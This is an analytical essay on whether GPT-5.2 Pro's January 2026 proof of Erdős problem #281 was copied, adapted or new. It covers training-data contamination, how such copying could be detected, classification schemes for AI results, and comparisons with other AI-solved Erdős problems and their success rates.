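Tao suggested that AI tools did not know Rogers' theorem because it was not available online. But Springer reprinted Halberstam and Roth's book in 1983, and AI companies have trained models on digitised books as well as web pages. If someone scanned the book, the model may have learned from the relevant pages even though Tao could not find them online.

The theorem could also be found on the web. Filaseta and his colleagues mention it in their 2007 paper, and a 2024 paper on covering systems applies it. An equivalent result appears in Simpson's 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Covering the Integers with Arithmetic Progressions*. For congruence classes with given moduli, Simpson finds the smallest number of remainders modulo P that the classes can cover, where P is a common multiple of the moduli. The classes cover the fewest remainders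 when all their residues are equal, which is Rogers' theorem up to a shift. The university's digital library has a scan of the whole thesis, but it is unclear when the scan went online.

Even with the scan online, the result would have been hard to find. Simpson did not know it as Rogers' theorem, so a search for that name would miss it. He told readers that most of the lemmas in the chapter "have little intrinsic interest" and that readers might prefer to skip ahead. In the scan's machine-readable text, the lemma's formula is garbled into stray letters and brackets, although the sentences around it are mostly legible. Simpson published the lemma again in a journal paper, *Exact coverings of the integers by arithmetic progressions* (1986), but its catalogue keywords concern exact coverings and the prime divisors of moduli and don't mention how little a set of classes can cover.

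Tao's explanation is therefore too strong, but probably close to the truth. Language models tend to learn facts better when they appear often in the training data, and this theorem appeared rarely and under different descriptions. A model that had learned it would also have had to connect it to #281, which even Tenenbaum is not known to have done before January 2026.

A Google DeepMind system had also missed it. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran their mathematics agent, Aletheia, on all the problems then marked as open on Bloom's site, including #281. They reported that it found published solutions to five of them, but not to #281. KoishiChan posted the team's correction when people wrongly announced #333 as a new AI solution. Aletheia had already found the published answer to that problem.

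### How close do earlier arguments come?

No known earlier text answers #281 by averaging. This is only moderate evidence that none exists, because such texts are hard to find. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of their project was checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. They counted nine new solutions at one stage and five by the end.

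One of their cases, Problem #1089, asks how many points in a high-dimensional space are needed to guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered it in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked the question. Someone could also have settled #281 without realising it, perhaps in a paper on dynamical systems that never mentions covering congruences.

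Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already discovered every AI solution not yet found in the literature. They suggest that people may have proved these results implicitly, as special cases of more general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant. If nobody wrote down a solution, the training data can't have included it, but could still have included a published theorem that implies it.

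According to Okonkwo, the model used Birkhoff's theorem in its proof of #281, although Fatou's lemma would have been enough. This is weak evidence that it did not copy a finished proof, since someone writing up the argument for publication might have noticed the shortcut. AI proofs are often more complicated than necessary. In its solution to #75, a problem about infinite graphs, Aletheia chose a doubly exponential function where a much more slowly growing one would have worked. But people also use a familiar theorem when a simpler one would do.

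The evidence for adaptation is better, because GPT-5.2 Pro seems to have adapted earlier arguments in other solutions from the same period. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, helped produce the results on #205, #401, #728 and #729, and stresses that the model's arguments closely follow earlier human ones. Its solution to #205 resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted on Bloom's site. The other three appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

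Selection also makes adaptation more likely, because the few Erdős problems that models solve will tend to be those for which the training data contains something useful. There is therefore more reason to suspect adaptation in a success than in an attempt chosen at random.

The earlier literature contained plenty to adapt. The main step of the averaging argument has been in print since 1985, in the proof of Vitaly Bergelson's intersectivity lemma, a result in ergodic theory. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … are sets in a probability space, each of measure at least c, then Fatou's lemma gives a point x that lies in Aₙ for a set of indices n with upper density at least c. The step in the #281 proof is the case where Aₙ is the set of profinite integers x for which x + n avoids all the chosen classes.

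Researchers in dynamical systems have also used the proof's setting for more than a decade. They study the integers not divisible by any modulus in a given list by placing them in a compact group with Haar measure. Training data that included their papers would have contained the all-zero case of #281 in nearly the same language as GPT-5.2 Pro's proof.

But the model may not have needed any of these papers. Birkhoff's theorem, Fatou's lemma and Dini's theorem are standard in university courses. The remaining step is to notice that the hypothesis also applies to the shifted classes. In the discussion thread, Tao judged the problem "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", though moving it into that setting would take some thought. If a specialist could find the proof without having seen it, a strong model could too.

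DeepSeek's failed proof is consistent with this, since its correct half suggests that the compactness argument is routine for language models. If the whole proof had been common in online texts, DeepSeek's model would have been more likely to reproduce it. But the two companies trained their models on different data, and DeepSeek's model may have been weaker.

Adaptation and assembly from textbook techniques are both more plausible than copying, but the evidence doesn't favour one over the other. They also overlap, since the averaging step Bergelson used for another problem is now a standard technique.

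### Contamination as a matter of degree

In AI evaluation, *contamination* usually means that the answer to a test question was in the model's training data. Tao treats it as a matter of degree. In his lecture, he lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often omit, along with the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost.

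Adamczewski and Bloom develop this into a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in its training data. Towards the other end, it builds something new from existing theorems and methods, which may count as genuine research. They warn that it can be hard to judge where a solution lies on this spectrum.

Problem #281 was heavily contaminated, since its answer follows in three steps from two published theorems, but GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was less so because it uses neither theorem. Usually the two go together, because a model that solves a problem is likely to take an easy route when the literature contains one. Tao's decision to move the result to Section 2 is therefore about the problem, and doesn't imply that the model copied anything.

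No proof by a language model is completely free of contamination in this broad sense. Tao points out that AI tools depend on a long human process he calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, find the right proof for it and absorb it into the standard toolkit. The results that GPT-5.2 Pro used had all been through this process, so the training data certainly included them. It is unclear whether the data also included this way of combining them.

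### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source. "Subconscious" is a metaphor, but the original author loses credit whether or not anyone intended it. A Lean check can't detect the problem, because a copied proof is as valid as an original one.

Three of Aletheia's correct solutions had earlier counterparts in the literature. The researchers searched its reasoning logs to see whether it had taken the solutions directly from those sources. They had a similar question about another internal model's solution to a stronger version of #75.

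| Problem | Earlier source | Result of the log search |
|---|---|---|
| #397 | A 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, with an essentially identical solution | No sign of direct copying |
| #659 | A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer, with essentially the same construction | Aletheia had not opened the post |
| #1089 | A remark in a 1981 paper | Aletheia had not opened the paper, but mentioned its sequel many times |
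| #75, stronger version | A 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors, with essentially the same argument | The researchers had difficulty telling |

The logs record which documents a system opened while working on a problem, but not what it had absorbed in training, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect leakage from the training data. By their definition, #1089 counts as an independent rediscovery because Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper. They still call it "a very likely case" of subconscious plagiarism, because Aletheia kept mentioning the paper's sequel, which has very similar bibliographic details.

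Outsiders can't even make this check for #281, because they don't have the model's full reasoning. If OpenAI kept it, its staff could see whether the model had opened any web pages. But they wouldn't know which documents to look for, as DeepMind's researchers did, because nobody has identified an earlier proof of #281 by averaging. Searching the reasoning for Rogers' theorem would show only whether the model had considered the other route.

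The term also fits some of the four possibilities better than others. If the model had reproduced an unknown proof, or closely followed one written for another problem, that earlier proof's author would deserve credit. A proof assembled from textbook techniques would require no such credit, since mathematicians routinely use Fatou's lemma without tracing its history.

### What other methods could detect

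The most direct way to check is to search the training data for text that matches the proof. Some research groups publish all of their models' training data, so anyone can search it, but OpenAI does not. Even with full access, a text search would find copied wording more easily than copied ideas. The averaging argument could be written in terms of random shifts, sieves or compact groups, and two versions might not share a distinctive sentence.

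A model can't have learned a solution that became known only after its training data ended, a fact that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* relies on. For #281, this rules out KoishiChan's comment and Tao's blog post as sources, but not older texts.

Another approach is to choose problems with no published answer. The mathematicians who run First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, use questions whose solutions they have found but never posted online. According to Scientific American, they also tried the questions on language models beforehand to make sure the answers weren't in the training data. A model that fails a question probably hasn't memorised the answer, although it may have seen the answer and failed to recall it. These precautions have to come before the test, so they can't help with #281.

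Repeated runs are easier to arrange. After an internal OpenAI model had solved a group of problems, Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) gave each one to ChatGPT-5.4 Pro five times. If GPT-5.2 Pro produced several different proofs of #281, it would be less likely that it had memorised a single source. The same proof every time would be harder to interpret, since a model can repeat an argument simply because it is the most natural one for that model to find. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in problem #1 twice by the same argument, although no solution was known when Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problem.

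Memorisation tests usually give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it continues word for word. They work best for passages that occur many times in the training data. A model trained on an argument only once or twice might have learned the idea without being able to reproduce its wording. Asking GPT-5.2 Pro to state Rogers' theorem, with web search off, would be a rough test of Tao's suggestion. A correct page reference would point to memory. The model might state the theorem correctly without remembering it, because the theorem has a short proof that the model might work out.

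*Training-data attribution* is meant to measure influence even when no wording matches. It estimates how much less likely a model would have been to give a certain answer if a particular document had been left out of its training. Retraining a large model for every document would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the effect from how each document would change the model's internal numerical settings. This requires access to both the settings and the documents, and OpenAI publishes neither for GPT-5.2 Pro. The estimates are also uncertain for large models, and thousands of documents may each have only a small influence on a long proof.

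A cleaner experiment would control the training data from the start. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes the mathematician Peter Sarnak's "AlphaZero Test", in which a theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without outside data or theory. (Pierre Deligne proved this conjecture, about the size of a certain sequence of integers, in the 1970s using advanced geometry.) A similar test for #281 could withhold all of ergodic theory, but that would also remove textbook techniques that any mathematician could use. To distinguish adaptation from assembly, one would have to keep the textbooks and remove only the closely related arguments. Someone would first have to find those arguments and decide which were close enough to remove.

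## How novel was the model's contribution?

We can assess what GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 added by comparing it with the published literature, regardless of what the model drew from its training data. Mathematical work can be new because it proves a theorem nobody had proved, gives a new proof of a known theorem, introduces a technique, or applies a standard technique to a question where no one had tried it. The same work may be new in only some of these ways.

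### What was new about the proof of #281

The theorem itself is barely new, since it follows in three steps from the Davenport–Erdős theorem and Rogers' theorem. Still, nobody is known to have stated this consequence before January 2026. Mathematicians give little credit for being first to a corollary that a specialist would call immediate, and Tenenbaum agreed that this one is immediate.

The claim to a new proof is much stronger, and it would hold even if the literature proof had been widely known. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument shares almost nothing with that proof and still works on the two-dimensional grid, where Rogers' theorem is false.

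GPT-5.2 Pro's proof contains no new technique. The averaging step appeared in Bergelson's 1985 paper, and Birkhoff's theorem, Fatou's lemma and Dini's theorem are older.

The use of these tools on covering congruences with arbitrary residues does seem new. Researchers in dynamical systems had already placed the case where all residues are zero in the same compact group, so the model's extension was small. But no one has found an earlier text that shifts one bad residue choice into another and then applies the hypothesis of #281 to the second.

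"A new application of a standard technique" also describes a good deal of human research. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in new ways, and that a small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, may solve even a famously hard problem. Experts can need a long time to tell an important new idea from a repackaged old one. The novelty of the #281 proof depends largely on how hard it was to see that averaging would work.

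### Obscure, or attacked with the wrong tools?

Tao judged #281 to be within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist. In the site's discussion thread, he also tried to explain why it had lasted so long. The people who had looked at it were mainly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences. Erdős and Graham must have known Birkhoff's theorem and the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, he wrote, but "would not instinctively reach for them". They knew the methods for covering congruences very well, and these looked relevant but turned out not to be. They may have thought the problem harder than it was because of this "mismatch of tools".

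This explains only why nobody found the ergodic proof. The short proof uses only tools from the specialists' own field, though hardly any of them knew Rogers' theorem. The ergodic proof also needs less theory than Tao's comment suggests, since Fatou's lemma, which every analyst knows, is enough. The missing step was the idea of shifting the congruence classes.

Feng and colleagues think the 13 problems that their own system answered were still considered open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They think the right expert could easily have solved any of them, except possibly #1051, which is about whether certain infinite sums are irrational. In their experience, human mathematicians very rarely announce a result that turns out to be in the literature already. They suspect this keeps happening with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are so simple that nobody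 would have noticed them if a person had found them.

#281 was not one of the 13, so their conclusion doesn't automatically cover it, and it differs from Tao's. If the problem was merely obscure, no qualified person had spent much time on it, and the model's main contribution was to pay attention to it. If qualified people had worked on it with the wrong tools, the model deserves credit for choosing better ones.

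The record suggests that #281 was considered open for so long because it was obscure. According to Tao's wiki, a problem stated only once, with little sign of follow-up work, probably belongs to the "long tail" of neglected and often easy problems. In January 2026, 45 years after the problem was stated, Bloom's page for it listed only a few easy observations. Tao did not say who had looked at the problem or for how long. A specialist might have spent an afternoon on it and failed because their tools didn't suit it, but there is no sign that anyone struggled with it for years.

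### The case for more credit

One reason to rate the result more highly than "low-hanging fruit" implies is that the model chose the right field without a hint. The wording of #281 strongly suggests covering congruences, to a language model as much as to a person, but GPT-5.2 Pro used ergodic theory instead. Tao thought that moving the problem into an ergodic setting was the step that would take a specialist some thought.

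Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a strong competitor, had failed on #281 a month earlier. A single failure is weak evidence of how hard a problem is, but it does show that not every leading system of the time would solve #281 on request. DeepSeek's failed proof is further evidence of this.

No expert did solve the problem, so the remark that the right expert could have done so also counts less against the model's contribution than it might seem to. Feng and colleagues note that experts' time is limited, and that AI could speed up the parts of mathematics where a lack of attention holds back progress.

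A proof is only part of a contribution. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argued that solving a problem is the first of five stages, followed by verifying the solution, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. He said that sites such as Bloom's already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them.

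The proof of #281 avoided that fate because Tao checked it and rewrote it in combinatorial language almost immediately. Much of its value to other mathematicians therefore came from human work by Tao and KoishiChan. The clearest example of later research from the episode is Kucheriaviy's paper on commutative rings, which grew from Tao's post about Rogers' theorem, not from the ergodic proof.

### Where the classification schemes put it

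Tao's wiki sorts results by the status of the problem, and its Section 2 also records how similar the AI proof is to the earlier one. For #281, it records that the proofs differ. Anyone who counts only the results in Section 1 will miss this difference.

Feng and colleagues sort their results into four categories. An "Autonomous Resolution" is the first correct solution to a problem, as far as they can tell. A "Partial AI Solution" applies the same standard to one part of a problem. In an "Independent Rediscovery", the AI solves the problem correctly and people then find an independent solution in the literature. In a "Literature Identification", the AI locates a published solution.

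The third version of the paper, dated 5 February 2026, classifies #281 inconsistently. The text lists it with #333, #397 and #1026 as results that people announced as new and later found to be redundant with the literature. Of the four, only #281 has a footnote saying that the AI solution is distinct from the one in the literature. Yet a table of "novel autonomous LLM results" lists #281 as an "Autonomous Resolution", although the caption says that the table leaves out independent rediscoveries.

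The table may simply not have been updated to match the text, but its classification can also be defended. Feng and colleagues count #652, a problem about distances between points in the plane, as an autonomous resolution even though Aletheia solved it by an immediate reduction to published results. They evidently didn't regard #652 as solved until someone had made that reduction. By the same standard, #281 was still unsolved on 17 January 2026, because nobody is known to have combined the two older theorems before then. The table would then be right, and "redundant" would be too strong.

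*Problem Hunting with LLMs*, the database of attempts by Ivanisvili and Seven, uses a third scheme, in which reviewers label each attempt. At least three of its labels could apply to #281. Two of them describe the theorem. These are "known", for an attempt that reproduces a known result, and "trivial", for one that follows immediately from standard results. The third, "accepted", describes the proof and is for an attempt that someone has verified, with a citation.

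Tao proposed yet another scheme in January 2026, a few days before Somani's query. Tao saw a trade-off between how much of the work AI had done and how difficult or novel the solution was, and described four kinds of result along that range:

1. AI solves a problem on its own, with a short proof that mostly follows a standard technique.
2. AI improves or modifies an existing solution.
3. People and AI work together closely, with AI supplying key calculations or steps, and reach a moderately complicated new solution.
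4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for code, references or pictures.

#281 belongs in the first group. Tao added that in many of these cases, though not all, people had found a very similar result in the literature, proved by a similar method. #281 is one of the exceptions, because the method was different.

The trade-off is partly a selection effect, as Tao explained in a later post described in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Autonomous AI is cheap to run on hundreds of problems, so it suits the many obscure ones, which often have straightforward solutions.

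### Other Erdős problems

It helps to keep the problem and the method apart when comparing #281 with other cases.

| Problem | AI result | Earlier solution | Comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| #333, on sums of sets of integers | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | A 1977 paper by Erdős | No difference reported |
| #1026 | AI-assisted, by early 2026 | Found after the announcement | No difference reported |
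| #397 | Aletheia, then GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle | A 2012 Chinese olympiad selection problem | Essentially identical |
| #281 | GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | Two theorems that together imply the answer | Rather different |
| #728, on divisibility | GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | None found | Close to work by Pomerance |
| #1196, on primitive sets | GPT-5.4 Pro, April 2026 | None, only weaker bounds | A route that people had not tried |
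| #90, the unit distance problem | Internal OpenAI model, May 2026 | None | Tools from a distant field |

#333 was an early warning. According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, posted a proof on Christmas morning in the belief that it was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem by a language model. A few hours later another user pointed to Erdős's own paper. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

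The most instructive comparison is with #728, which the same pair solved less than two weeks before Somani's query. Tao called it a milestone because, as far as anyone knew, the result was not in the literature, although similar results proved by similar methods were. In March 2026 he added that the AI's methods were very close to those of an earlier paper. So #728 was a new theorem with a familiar proof, whereas #281 was a known theorem with an unfamiliar proof. Classifying them by the status of the problem ranks #728 higher, but classifying them by how much their methods differ from earlier ones would rank #281 higher. When Tao first placed #281 in Section 1, both the theorem and the proof appeared to be new.

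#1196 was new in both, and people had tried hard to solve it. It concerns *primitive sets*, in which no number divides another. Each set has a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are large, the score can be at most slightly above 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture about these scores in his doctoral thesis, had tried to prove this one too and got stuck.

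GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem #1196 in about 80 minutes from a single prompt. Its method, which people explained and refined in the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, uses a random walk that starts at a very large number and keeps dividing by prime powers. When the walk is at n, it divides by each prime power pᵏ that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, it can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. The probabilities add up to 1 for every n, in this case because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

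Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. One can also arrange the walk so that it visits each large number a with probability very close to 1/(a log a). The score of the set is then almost exactly the probability that the walk visits it, so the score can't be much greater than 1.

Like the proof of #281, the proof of #1196 replaces a question about sizes of sets with a question about probability, and uses a tool well known in a neighbouring area. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that everyone who worked on #1196 had begun with the same standard moves and had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". This resembles his account of #281, but for #1196 there is documented human effort to support it. Nature (2026) also singled out #1196 because the proof's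 strategy surprised specialists, unlike those of other AI solutions.

Even so, it isn't clear how much insight the model's choice required. Tao commented that several similar random walks have less convenient formulas and would not have settled the problem immediately, so in a sense the AI was "lucky" to find the one that did. Another participant replied that there was a structural reason why this walk works so well, but also suspected some luck. The published summary of the model's reasoning shows the model starting with a random-chain argument, dropping it to search for counterexamples and then returning to it. The summary never mentions the function that defines the walk, so outsiders can't tell how the model found it, just as they can't tell how it found its proof of #281.

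An OpenAI model's work on the unit distance problem was much more novel than the proof of #281. The problem is to determine how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the answer. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, which no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Quanta Magazine quotes Gowers as saying that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, and that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close to that". The proof of #281 was one of those previous proofs. Within weeks, mathematicians had improved the unit distance result and used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous conjecture, but nothing comparable has followed from the #281 proof.

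### Counting the failures

In January 2026, Tao estimated a success rate of one or two percent, or between 6 and 13 solutions among the 600 or so open problems. In the database behind the estimate, "solved" means only that a model claimed to have a solution.

Three larger tests have exact totals.

| Test | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 problems | 13 | 1.9% |
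| The same test, apparently new solutions only | 700 problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| A second Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |

Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of its 700 answers as possibly correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and another 50 correct but worthless, because they answered a misreading of the question. Of the remaining 13, only four still appeared new in the February version, after readers helped trace more of them to the literature. The team's experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

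The second DeepMind result is also smaller than it first appeared. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved.

The problems in the table are not equally hard, although their percentages are close. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős because a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. #281 would almost certainly not have met that standard. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that, by August 2026, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of the same calibre as those 68. Adamczewski and Bloom name #90, #146 and #183 as famous problems that AI had solved, and contrast them with the many obscure ones that needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

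GPT-5.2 Pro worked on #281 for 41 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra's two successes in the main test took 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247. Astra's other 66 attempts ran out of budget before finding a solution, so Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of one solution at roughly $10,000. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems, but all the runs together cost over $220,000.

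These rates affect what the proof of #281 shows about GPT-5.2 Pro. Somani needed only one prompt, but many other people were trying models on Bloom's list that winter, so a one-prompt success somewhere on the list was to be expected. The failures got little attention. The rates don't make the proof any less original, since nobody arrives at a correct proof by chance.

#281 is an early case, and AI mathematics has moved a long way since. The number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose from 483 around the end of January 2026 to 565 in early August, or about 14 a month, compared with fewer than six a month between January 2024 and August 2025. (Both figures include human solutions and rediscovered old ones.) The results have also become much more important. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a famous problem in algebra, which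 he said he had found using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra then disproved the conjecture in problem #1, which Erdős had posed in 1931, at the age of 18, and later called "perhaps my first serious problem". Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems himself, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."
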